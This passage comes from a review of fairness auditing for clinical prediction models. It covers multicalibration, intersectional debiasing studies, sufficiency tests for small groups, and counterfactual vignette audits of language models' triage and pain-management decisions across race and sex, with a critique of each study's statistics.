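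The shift also exposes a second error. The women left in the 20–30% band have an average prediction of 25%, but only 21.25% of them are ill. On the next pass, the algorithm finds that their predictions are 3.75 points too high on average and lowers them. The 200 who moved up are now in other bands, which also need checking.

The process has to stop eventually because each update lowers the sum of squared errors on the data by at least some minimum amount, and the sum can't fall below zero. For example, correcting an error of 15 points in 200 people lowers it by 200 × 0.15², or 4.5. Because each update makes the model more accurate on the data, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues could also prove that multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all, and that a large change to a model's predictions is an improvement.

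These guarantees hold for future patients only if the algorithm doesn't fit the quirks of its data. Reusing the same patients risks this, because the bands the algorithm checks depend on its earlier shifts. Using new patients for every update would avoid the problem but require a great deal of data. The team instead used a technique from privacy research, in which the algorithm submits its current average for a group and band and receives either confirmation that the figure is close enough or a slightly noisy correction. These responses reveal little about any individual patient, so the results carry over better to new ones. Each group must still make up some minimum share of the population, and finding miscalibrated groups is as hard in the worst case as the search described above.

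Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and its developers think equalising them is sometimes wrong. Their example is Tay–Sachs disease, an inherited disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi patients to equalise false positives would give them wrong information. A genetics company should instead predict accurately within both populations, even if that leaves more false positives in one. Multicalibration cannot correct for disease that doctors failed to record.

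### Single-axis and combined corrections in emergency departments

*Intersectional and marginal debiasing in prediction models for emergency admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting a model for combined groups works better than correcting it for one category at a time. The models predicted, soon after patients arrived, whether they would be admitted to hospital. Staff could then start looking for a bed hours before the doctor decided, so patients the model missed could wait longer.

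The data covered 160,016 adult visits to a Boston hospital and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. For adults, the team crossed gender with five ethnoracial groups to form ten combined groups. For children, they treated race and Hispanic ethnicity as separate categories. With both linear and tree-based models, they used one method, based on multicalibration, to improve calibration and another to reduce false-negative rates. The single-axis version corrected for each category separately, while the combined version corrected for their intersections.

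| Adults, measured across combined groups | No correction | Single-axis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| False-negative rate | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

The combined correction reduced calibration error by about twice as much as the single-axis correction. Its advantage for false negatives was smaller, at about 7 fewer missed admissions per 1,000 admitted patients. Among children, calibration error fell from 0.111 to 0.086 with single-axis correction and to 0.080 with combined correction, so single-axis correction achieved most of the improvement.

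Overall performance barely changed. The AUC for adults was 0.85 without correction and 0.84 or 0.85 with combined correction, and for children it fell from 0.88 to 0.87. But the AUC can't show whether the corrected models missed fewer admissions by flagging more people.

Lett and colleagues randomly divided each dataset into training and test halves 100 times, then compared the 100 results for each type of correction. Many of the differences in false-negative rates had P values below 0.001. These P values need careful interpretation because the 100 test halves all came from the same patients, and using 1,000 divisions would make the P values smaller still without adding any patients. The tests show that one correction consistently beat another on these data, but not how precisely the result would carry over to other patients.

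This distinction matters a great deal for the smallest groups. The children's data included only 19 visits by non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys, 10 of which ended in admission. If a model missed 2 of those 10, the 95% interval for the true false-negative rate would run from about 3% to 56%, however many times the team reshuffled the data. When the team set a very strict tolerance and let the correction method adjust for very small groups, the model fitted the training data too closely, and calibration in some combined groups got worse on the test data.

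The models learned to predict doctors' admission decisions, which may not match patients' need for a bed. In the adult data, doctors admitted 36% of white women and 11% of Black women. Some of that difference may reflect how ill the patients were, or patients without a regular doctor tending to use the emergency department for milder problems. If some of it reflects doctors sending home Black women who needed a bed, a perfectly calibrated model would reproduce that pattern. The study compares ways of predicting doctors' decisions more evenly across groups. Such predictions are useful for arranging beds but would be a poor basis for deciding who needs one.

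### Combining several corrections

Developers can correct a model by changing the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested 12 such corrections, alone and in combination, on seven types of model. On synthetic data with planted biases, single corrections reduced the gap in *equalized odds*, a measure based on both true-positive and false-positive rates, by an average of 0.018, and combinations reduced it by 0.033.

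The results were much worse on real records. The team used data from 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, from the same stroke-prediction task as the audit in the previous section, and compared groups defined by both race and gender.

| Stroke prediction | Single corrections | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
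| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

About three-quarters of the attempts failed to narrow the gap, and the average attempt widened it. Combinations of corrections were slightly more likely to help but did more harm on average. Corrections probably worked better in the synthetic tests because each planted bias had a correction designed for it, whereas nobody knows in advance which biases a hospital's records contain.

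One of the better versions, a random forest with reweighted data and balanced resampling, reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while its AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.813. But chance could produce large gaps in the earlier audit of this task, and the best of many versions probably did well partly by chance, so a hospital would need to test the chosen version on new patients. The tables of the best versions list gaps, AUC and accuracy but not miss rates, so readers can't tell whether a gap narrowed because the model caught more strokes in the worst-served group or fewer in the others.

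Corrections also interacted badly in a much larger dataset, so small groups can't be the whole explanation. In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues used 376,357 records from an Irish healthcare organisation to predict which members would be dissatisfied. Each combined group had at least 9,217 records. Asian men aged 65 or over originally received favourable predictions only a third as often as white men of the same age. A correction during training raised this ratio to 0.99, but adding corrections before and after training lowered it to 0.78. Although the outcome was not clinical, developers of clinical models should also compare results with and without each added correction, and keep it only if it helps.

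### When equal errors leave patients worse off

A program that flags nobody has a miss rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in every group. Kearns and colleagues use this to show that at least one model always satisfies their limits. The reweighted intensive care model described earlier came close to flagging nobody and missed most deaths.

Less extreme corrections can do the same kind of harm. Suppose a hospital has three versions of a model with similar false-positive rates.

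| Version | Miss rate, group A | Miss rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Some of group A's alerts suppressed | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Retrained with better data on group B | 12% | 22% | 10 points |

A hospital that wanted the smallest gap would choose the second version, which misses 20 more cases per 100 sick people in group A and helps nobody in group B. A hospital that wanted to minimise the worst group's miss rate would choose the third, which catches 8 more cases per 100 sick people in group B but misses 2 more per 100 in group A. Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by making the model worse for group A, as the second version does, because the worst miss rate stays at 30%.

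The rule ranks the first two versions equally, so the hospital should break ties by choosing the version with fewer errors in the other groups. The rule also can't rely on miss rates alone, because flagging every patient would reduce them all to zero. Subgroup net benefit avoids this problem because it counts both missed cases and false alarms. A developer who retrains the model to improve the worst observed rate may be correcting noise. Partial pooling reduces this risk.

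The rule is also open to a moral objection. If a disease is very hard to detect in one group, following the rule might cause many extra errors in other groups for a tiny improvement in that one. Hospitals can limit this by deciding beforehand how many extra errors in other groups they would accept.

### When groups become too small to judge

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the usual fairness criteria stop working as groups shrink. They count 2,592 combined groups in Europe from three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. If the groups are divided further, each eventually contains one person. The model is then either 100% or 0% accurate for each group, and comparing these figures cannot show whether it is fair.

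They set three conditions for a better criterion. It should not apply a lower standard to disadvantaged groups, should follow one idea of fairness consistently, and should not reward anyone for collecting less data or knowingly making wrong predictions. Requiring equal performance makes the third condition hard to meet, because a developer can equalize performance by making the model worse for some people. They instead propose sufficiency, which requires the model to perform well enough for every group, and offer two tests for it. Unless the data show otherwise, the optimist's test assumes that performance is good enough and the pessimist's test assumes that it is not.

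Suppose a hospital requires a model to detect at least 75% of sick patients in every group. The intervals below use the team's formula, which adds and subtracts 1.64 standard errors.

| Sick patients in the group | Detected | Interval | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 77% to 83% | Pass | Pass |
| 20 | 85% | 72% to 98% | Pass | Fail |
| 20 | 60% | 42% to 78% | Pass | Fail |

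The optimist's test passes a group in which the model missed 8 of 20 sick patients, and the pessimist's test fails one in which it missed only 3. Both groups are too small for either result to be much evidence about the model. But the pessimist's test gives the hospital a reason to collect more data on both groups, while the optimist's test discourages it from investigating.

Himmelreich and colleagues checked for this problem by training models on growing samples from standard datasets. Scores on both tests tended to rise as the data grew, so the optimist's test did not seem to discourage data collection. But these models learned from the extra data and improved. A hospital that audits a model it has bought can't improve the model by collecting more test data, so it still has an incentive not to collect more.

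The pessimist's test therefore suits clinical models better, with two changes. The first is to replace the formula with an exact calculation. The formula gives an interval of zero width when the model detects every sick patient in a group, so a group with only one sick patient could pass. Under the exact calculation, a group needs at least 11 sick patients to demonstrate a detection rate of 75%, even if the model detects all of them. With hundreds of combined groups, some will always be below that number, and a hospital that required every group to pass could never use any model. The second change is therefore to mark those groups as untested and add new patients to the count until the groups are large enough to judge.

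## Auditing language models with altered patient descriptions

Because a language model works from text, an auditor can write descriptions of a dozen more sick patients from a small group in an afternoon, whereas an auditor of an X-ray reader may have to wait a year for that many real ones. In a *counterfactual vignette* audit, the auditor takes a patient description, changes only the demographic details and compares the model's decisions. Every group then has otherwise identical cases, so case mix can't explain a gap between groups.

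1. Choose the cases and fix the clinical facts, such as symptoms, pulse and medications.
2. Write a version of each case for every group, changing only the words that identify the group.
3. Put the same question to the model several times for each version, in separate conversations.
4. Average the answers within each case, then compare the versions case by case.

Repeating each question matters because a language model can give different answers to identical questions, and the auditor needs to know how often that happens before attributing a change to race or sex. Repeats make each case's average steadier, but even a thousand repeats of 50 cases don't increase the number of cases sampled.

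Most of these audits concern triage, in which staff decide how urgently each emergency patient needs care. They use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (can wait).

### Why single changes miss a joint effect

Suppose an auditor has 100 cases that each describe a white man. The auditor changes "white" to "Black" in one set of copies and "man" to "woman" in another, and the model's average triage level is 3.0 in all three sets. Changing race or sex alone doesn't appear to affect the average. But the audit never changes both words in the same case, so it would not show whether the model rates 40 of the 100 patients one level less urgent when they are described as Black women.

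A *full factorial design* includes every combination:

| Average triage level | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Black patients | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The auditor can then calculate the interaction contrast:

(Black woman − Black man) − (white woman − white man) = (3.4 − 3.0) − (3.0 − 3.0) = 0.4

This is additive-scale interaction measured in triage levels. As with patients' risks, the contrast can be zero even when the model treats groups unequally, so the auditor should publish the four averages too.

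Estimating the contrast takes about twice as many cases as estimating a gap between two groups with the same precision, if all four averages vary independently and by about the same amount.

Crossing four races with two sexes gives eight versions of each case, and adding three types of insurance gives 24. Cost is rarely a good reason to avoid testing every combination. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid $14.68 for more than 37,000 answers from commercial services.

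### Audits that crossed race with sex

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) described each of 190 real emergency patients with every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, then gave the resulting 2,280 descriptions to seven models. The table shows the average triage levels for four of the models and the contrast calculated from those averages.

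| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.046 | 2.753 | 2.584 | 2.584 | +0.293 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.783 | 2.733 | 2.566 | 2.333 | −0.183 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.095 | 3.000 | 2.714 | 2.523 | −0.096 |
| o3-mini | 2.858 | 2.879 | 2.879 | 2.874 | −0.026 |

GPT-4o mini rated white women as more urgent than white men, but it rated Black women and Black men the same. Adding the separate differences for race and sex predicts a level of 2.291 for Black women. GPT-4o mini gave them a level of 2.584, which is less urgent than predicted but more urgent than its level for either white group. Claude 3 Haiku instead rated Black women as more urgent than the sum predicts. The contrasts for the three models not shown are within 0.08 of zero, so the seven models do not share a joint effect.

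These contrasts are uncertain. Lee and colleagues did not report them or any margin of error for them. Their significance test labelled "Sex × Race" checks whether any of the twelve groups differs from the rest, so a model that responded only to race could produce a significant result. The averages for the first three models in the table are multiples of 1/65, 1/60 and 1/42, which suggests they come from only 65, 60 and 42 patients. Lee and colleagues say white men were the lowest priority in every model, but their averages show this in only three of the seven, and one of those three is a tie.

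When the team asked GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, its contrast fell to about 0.12. Differences between groups generally shrank with this instruction, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering by default, had no significant differences.

The pain audit by Young and Matthews crossed four races with two sexes. It used six new cases and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier project. The descriptions either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. The audit covered 17 models in 24 configurations, where a configuration is a model with particular settings. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids.

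None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. On the 50 clinician-written cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of white men by more than 0.17 points, which is too small to matter clinically. Six differences remained significant after a less strict correction within single models, and in all six the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often. The opioid results were less precise, and some intervals extended to gaps of about 16 percentage points.

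The six new cases alone were too few to give a statistically significant result after correction for seven comparisons. Even if all six had shown a difference in the same direction, the p-value would have been 2/64, or 0.031.

Young and Matthews compared each group with white men, so they tested the joint disparity for Black women but not the interaction. Another researcher could calculate the interaction, because their design contains all the combinations needed and they published every answer.

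### A borderline result for Black women

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) also crossed four races with two sexes. ClinicalBERT is a 2019 model that predicts missing words in medical notes. Soetan inserted each group's description into 98 sentences from hospital records and measured the probability the model assigned to various words. Soetan reports, for example, that "presented" was more likely for Black women than for white men (P = 0.050), and interprets this as the model portraying Black women as passive.

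That part of the audit tested six words in seven groups. Of these 42 comparisons, about two would have P values of 0.05 or less by chance alone. Soetan reports that the finding survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but a P value of 0.050 can survive it only if every other comparison is significant too, and only eight of the 42 were. To survive, the largest of the eight published P values would have to be no more than 0.05 × 8/42, or about 0.0095.

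Four of the eight findings do survive. ClinicalBERT gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for both Black men and Black women than for white men. Because the pattern appears for both sexes, these findings are better evidence of a difference by race than of anything specific to Black women. "Presented" is also a routine medical word, as in "the patient presented with chest pain", so a small change in its probability would be weak evidence about passivity even if the change were certain.

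### Audits without a full crossing

In the best-known audit, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected 1.7 million answers. One version was a control without demographic details, and the others gave the patient different identities, some of them combined. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. Because the audit did not cross every category with every other, it can show that a combined label changes answers, but not always whether the change exceeds the sum of the separate labels' effects.

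In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They created the pairs from a Boston hospital's records. The share of pairs in which the two descriptions received different triage levels ranged from 9.9% with GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% with Nemotron 3 Super.

Much of this variation may have nothing to do with gender. In one condition, Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced the pronouns with "they", which should make the two texts in a pair identical. Nemotron's answers still differed in 63.5% of pairs. DeepSeek V3.1's answers differed in 11.9%, compared with 12.0% when the descriptions included gender.

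The direction of the changes is better evidence. When DeepSeek gave the two versions different urgency levels, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Among patients with chest pain, the ratio was 9.1, with the woman rated less urgent in 91 cases and the man in 10. The overall ratio fell to 1.00 when the descriptions omitted name, age and gender.

The team also split the results by race. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.79 for Hispanic patients, 2.14 for white patients and 1.92 for Black patients. These differences don't establish a joint effect of race and gender. Every patient kept their own race, so the racial groups contained different people with different illnesses. A group with more chest pain could have a higher ratio even if race didn't affect the model's output. The descriptions also conveyed race only through first names. The team plans a further audit that changes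 race as well as gender.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one detail at a time to 352 children's emergency records, such as the family's insurance or need for an interpreter. They tested ten models and told them to ignore these details. One small model still changed its triage level in 16% of comparisons, and in 5% after the team trained it further on triage cases. Because the team never added two details together, the study can't show whether needing an interpreter matters more for an uninsured child than for an insured one.

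### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model, called agents, discuss a case and agree on an answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this discussion removes bias. They built teams of five agents from each of five models and organised the discussion in four ways. They changed the patient's race in 120 real emergency cases and, separately, the patient's sex in 118.

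In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the final decision gave the Black version more urgent care than the white version, by an average of 0.02 to 0.07 triage levels, or a net 2 to 7 levels per 100 patients. Removing every racial term from the material used for the final decision changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the agents' earlier triage levels already reflected the gap. In a further test with written explanations, the two versions received different levels in 62 of 720 paired runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race, so an auditor could not have detected the problem by reading the explanations alone.

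The direction of the gap is well supported. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, and the Black version received more urgent care in 57 of the 60 runs and equal care in the other three. But every run used the same 120 cases, so the runs are not 60 independent confirmations. The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that every model has at least one team structure that amplifies its gap. In one structure, Qwen3's gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047, a difference of one triage level across 360 pairs of decisions.

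The team never changed race and sex together, so their results can't show whether the gap was larger for Black women or Black men. Their main remedy, giving each agent a different demographic version of the same patient, reduced disagreement between the agents by 67% to 94% in the structure where every agent reads all the others' answers. They also tried removing demographic details from every agent's description, which removes the gap by design, and accuracy hardly changed.

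### When a changed answer is not harm

If an irrelevant detail changes a model's answer, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Wang and colleagues compared the teams' decisions with the levels in the hospital's records. In four of the five models, the errors were slightly smaller for the Black versions, because the models tended to underrate urgency and the Black versions received more urgent levels. The gap can still cause harm, because moving one patient up the emergency queue moves another down.

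A calibration audit would also have missed the bias that EQUITRIAGE found in DeepSeek V3.1. The model had the strongest bias against women of the models tested, but among patients it placed at the same triage level, the hospital had admitted women and men at rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Young and Matthews describe the changed answers as disagreements between predictions, not as measured harm.

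Some demographic facts matter clinically. A 30-year-old woman with sudden lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, so a model may be right to rank her above a man with the same symptoms. EQUITRIAGE left 22 sex-linked cases, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, out of its comparisons, but many other conditions are more likely in one sex. Lee and colleagues assumed that sex should make no difference because the triage guidelines have no separate rules for women and men, but they accepted that sex can sometimes justify a different decision.

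The interaction contrast avoids part of this difficulty. If sex is equally relevant clinically for Black and white patients, its effect appears in both halves of the contrast and cancels out. A non-zero contrast is then harder to justify medically than a simple gap between women and men, provided the auditor has enough cases to rule out chance.

### Names, labels and careless edits

A name conveys more than race and sex. In EQUITRIAGE, replacing one name with another from the same racial and gender group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, changed Gemini 3 Flash's triage level in 18.5% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an identical question was repeated. An auditor who used one name for each group could easily mistake the effect of that name for racial bias.

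In the pain audit, a model called Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Young and Matthews had used two names for white men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and traced most of the difference to Greg Baker. When they compared the other groups with Todd Walsh alone, the average difference fell from 0.13 points to 0.01. They did not test this formally, but the name probably affected the ratings, which is a good reason to use several names per group.

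Another limitation of changing labels is that adding the word "Black" to a description leaves the rest of the record unchanged. A Black woman's real notes may also reflect a longer wait, a missing test or a doctor who doubted her account. The counterfactual design deliberately removes those differences, so it measures how a model responds to a label, which is much narrower than how it would treat the people the label describes. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) varied 32 other patient details, each in a positive and a negative form, and found that these could also lead to discriminatory triage. Removing race and sex from a record is therefore not enough to make a model's decisions fair.

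Careless edits can also produce descriptions that make no sense. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) placed a sentence stating the patient's race and sex before each of 150 medical exam questions. They used every combination of three racial groups and two sexes, and the six models they tested changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. When a question did not open with the patient's age, their program inserted "45-year-old", even if the case concerned a newborn. A model might change its answer because of that contradiction, so the 20.3% does not measure bias alone. *Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges the problem and calls its method a stress test.

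An edit can also make an audit too easy to pass. In a pilot for the pain audit, the descriptions included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that rating in every answer, and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of answers. Copying the rating involves no judgement that could be biased, so the team removed the ratings.

### Linking changed answers to what happened to patients

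*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study by researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas that could identify wrong answers. The researchers took records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, but only one of whom later got worse. They asked several models whom to see first, then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. If a model then switched to the other patient, the detail had moved the sicker person down the queue.

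The researchers ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail about the patient. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused a harmful switch in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising phrases caused harmful switches 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more often than neutral phrases for the same fact. Adding race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm.

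This is stronger evidence about harm than a changed triage level, and it suggests that stating a patient's race may matter less than how staff write about the patient. If staff describe Black women as frequent visitors more often than other patients, that description would harm Black women more even if the model ignored race. The study added only one detail at a time, but a factorial version could also test whether the description does more damage when the patient is a Black woman.

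### How old the tested models are

Companies release new models faster than researchers publish audits. Lee and colleagues' paper, published in June 2026, tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, which were roughly two years old by late 2026. EQUITRIAGE tested models from 2025 and early 2026. The pain audit collected its answers in November 2026 and included Beam, a model released the month before, but its OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were small ones from 2025, and all three companies had since released newer generations.

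None of the audits that crossed race with sex tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The pain audit found smaller differences than Lee and colleagues did, but the two used different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are less biased. Older results still matter to hospitals that run older models on their own computers, as some do to protect patients' privacy.

The same model can behave differently across installations. The pain audit tested a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on a local computer and a less compressed copy through a commercial service. The less compressed copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often, although the two copies gave almost the same pain ratings. The two installations also used different software, so compression may not be the cause. A hospital should therefore audit the exact version and settings it plans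 to use, and repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes either.
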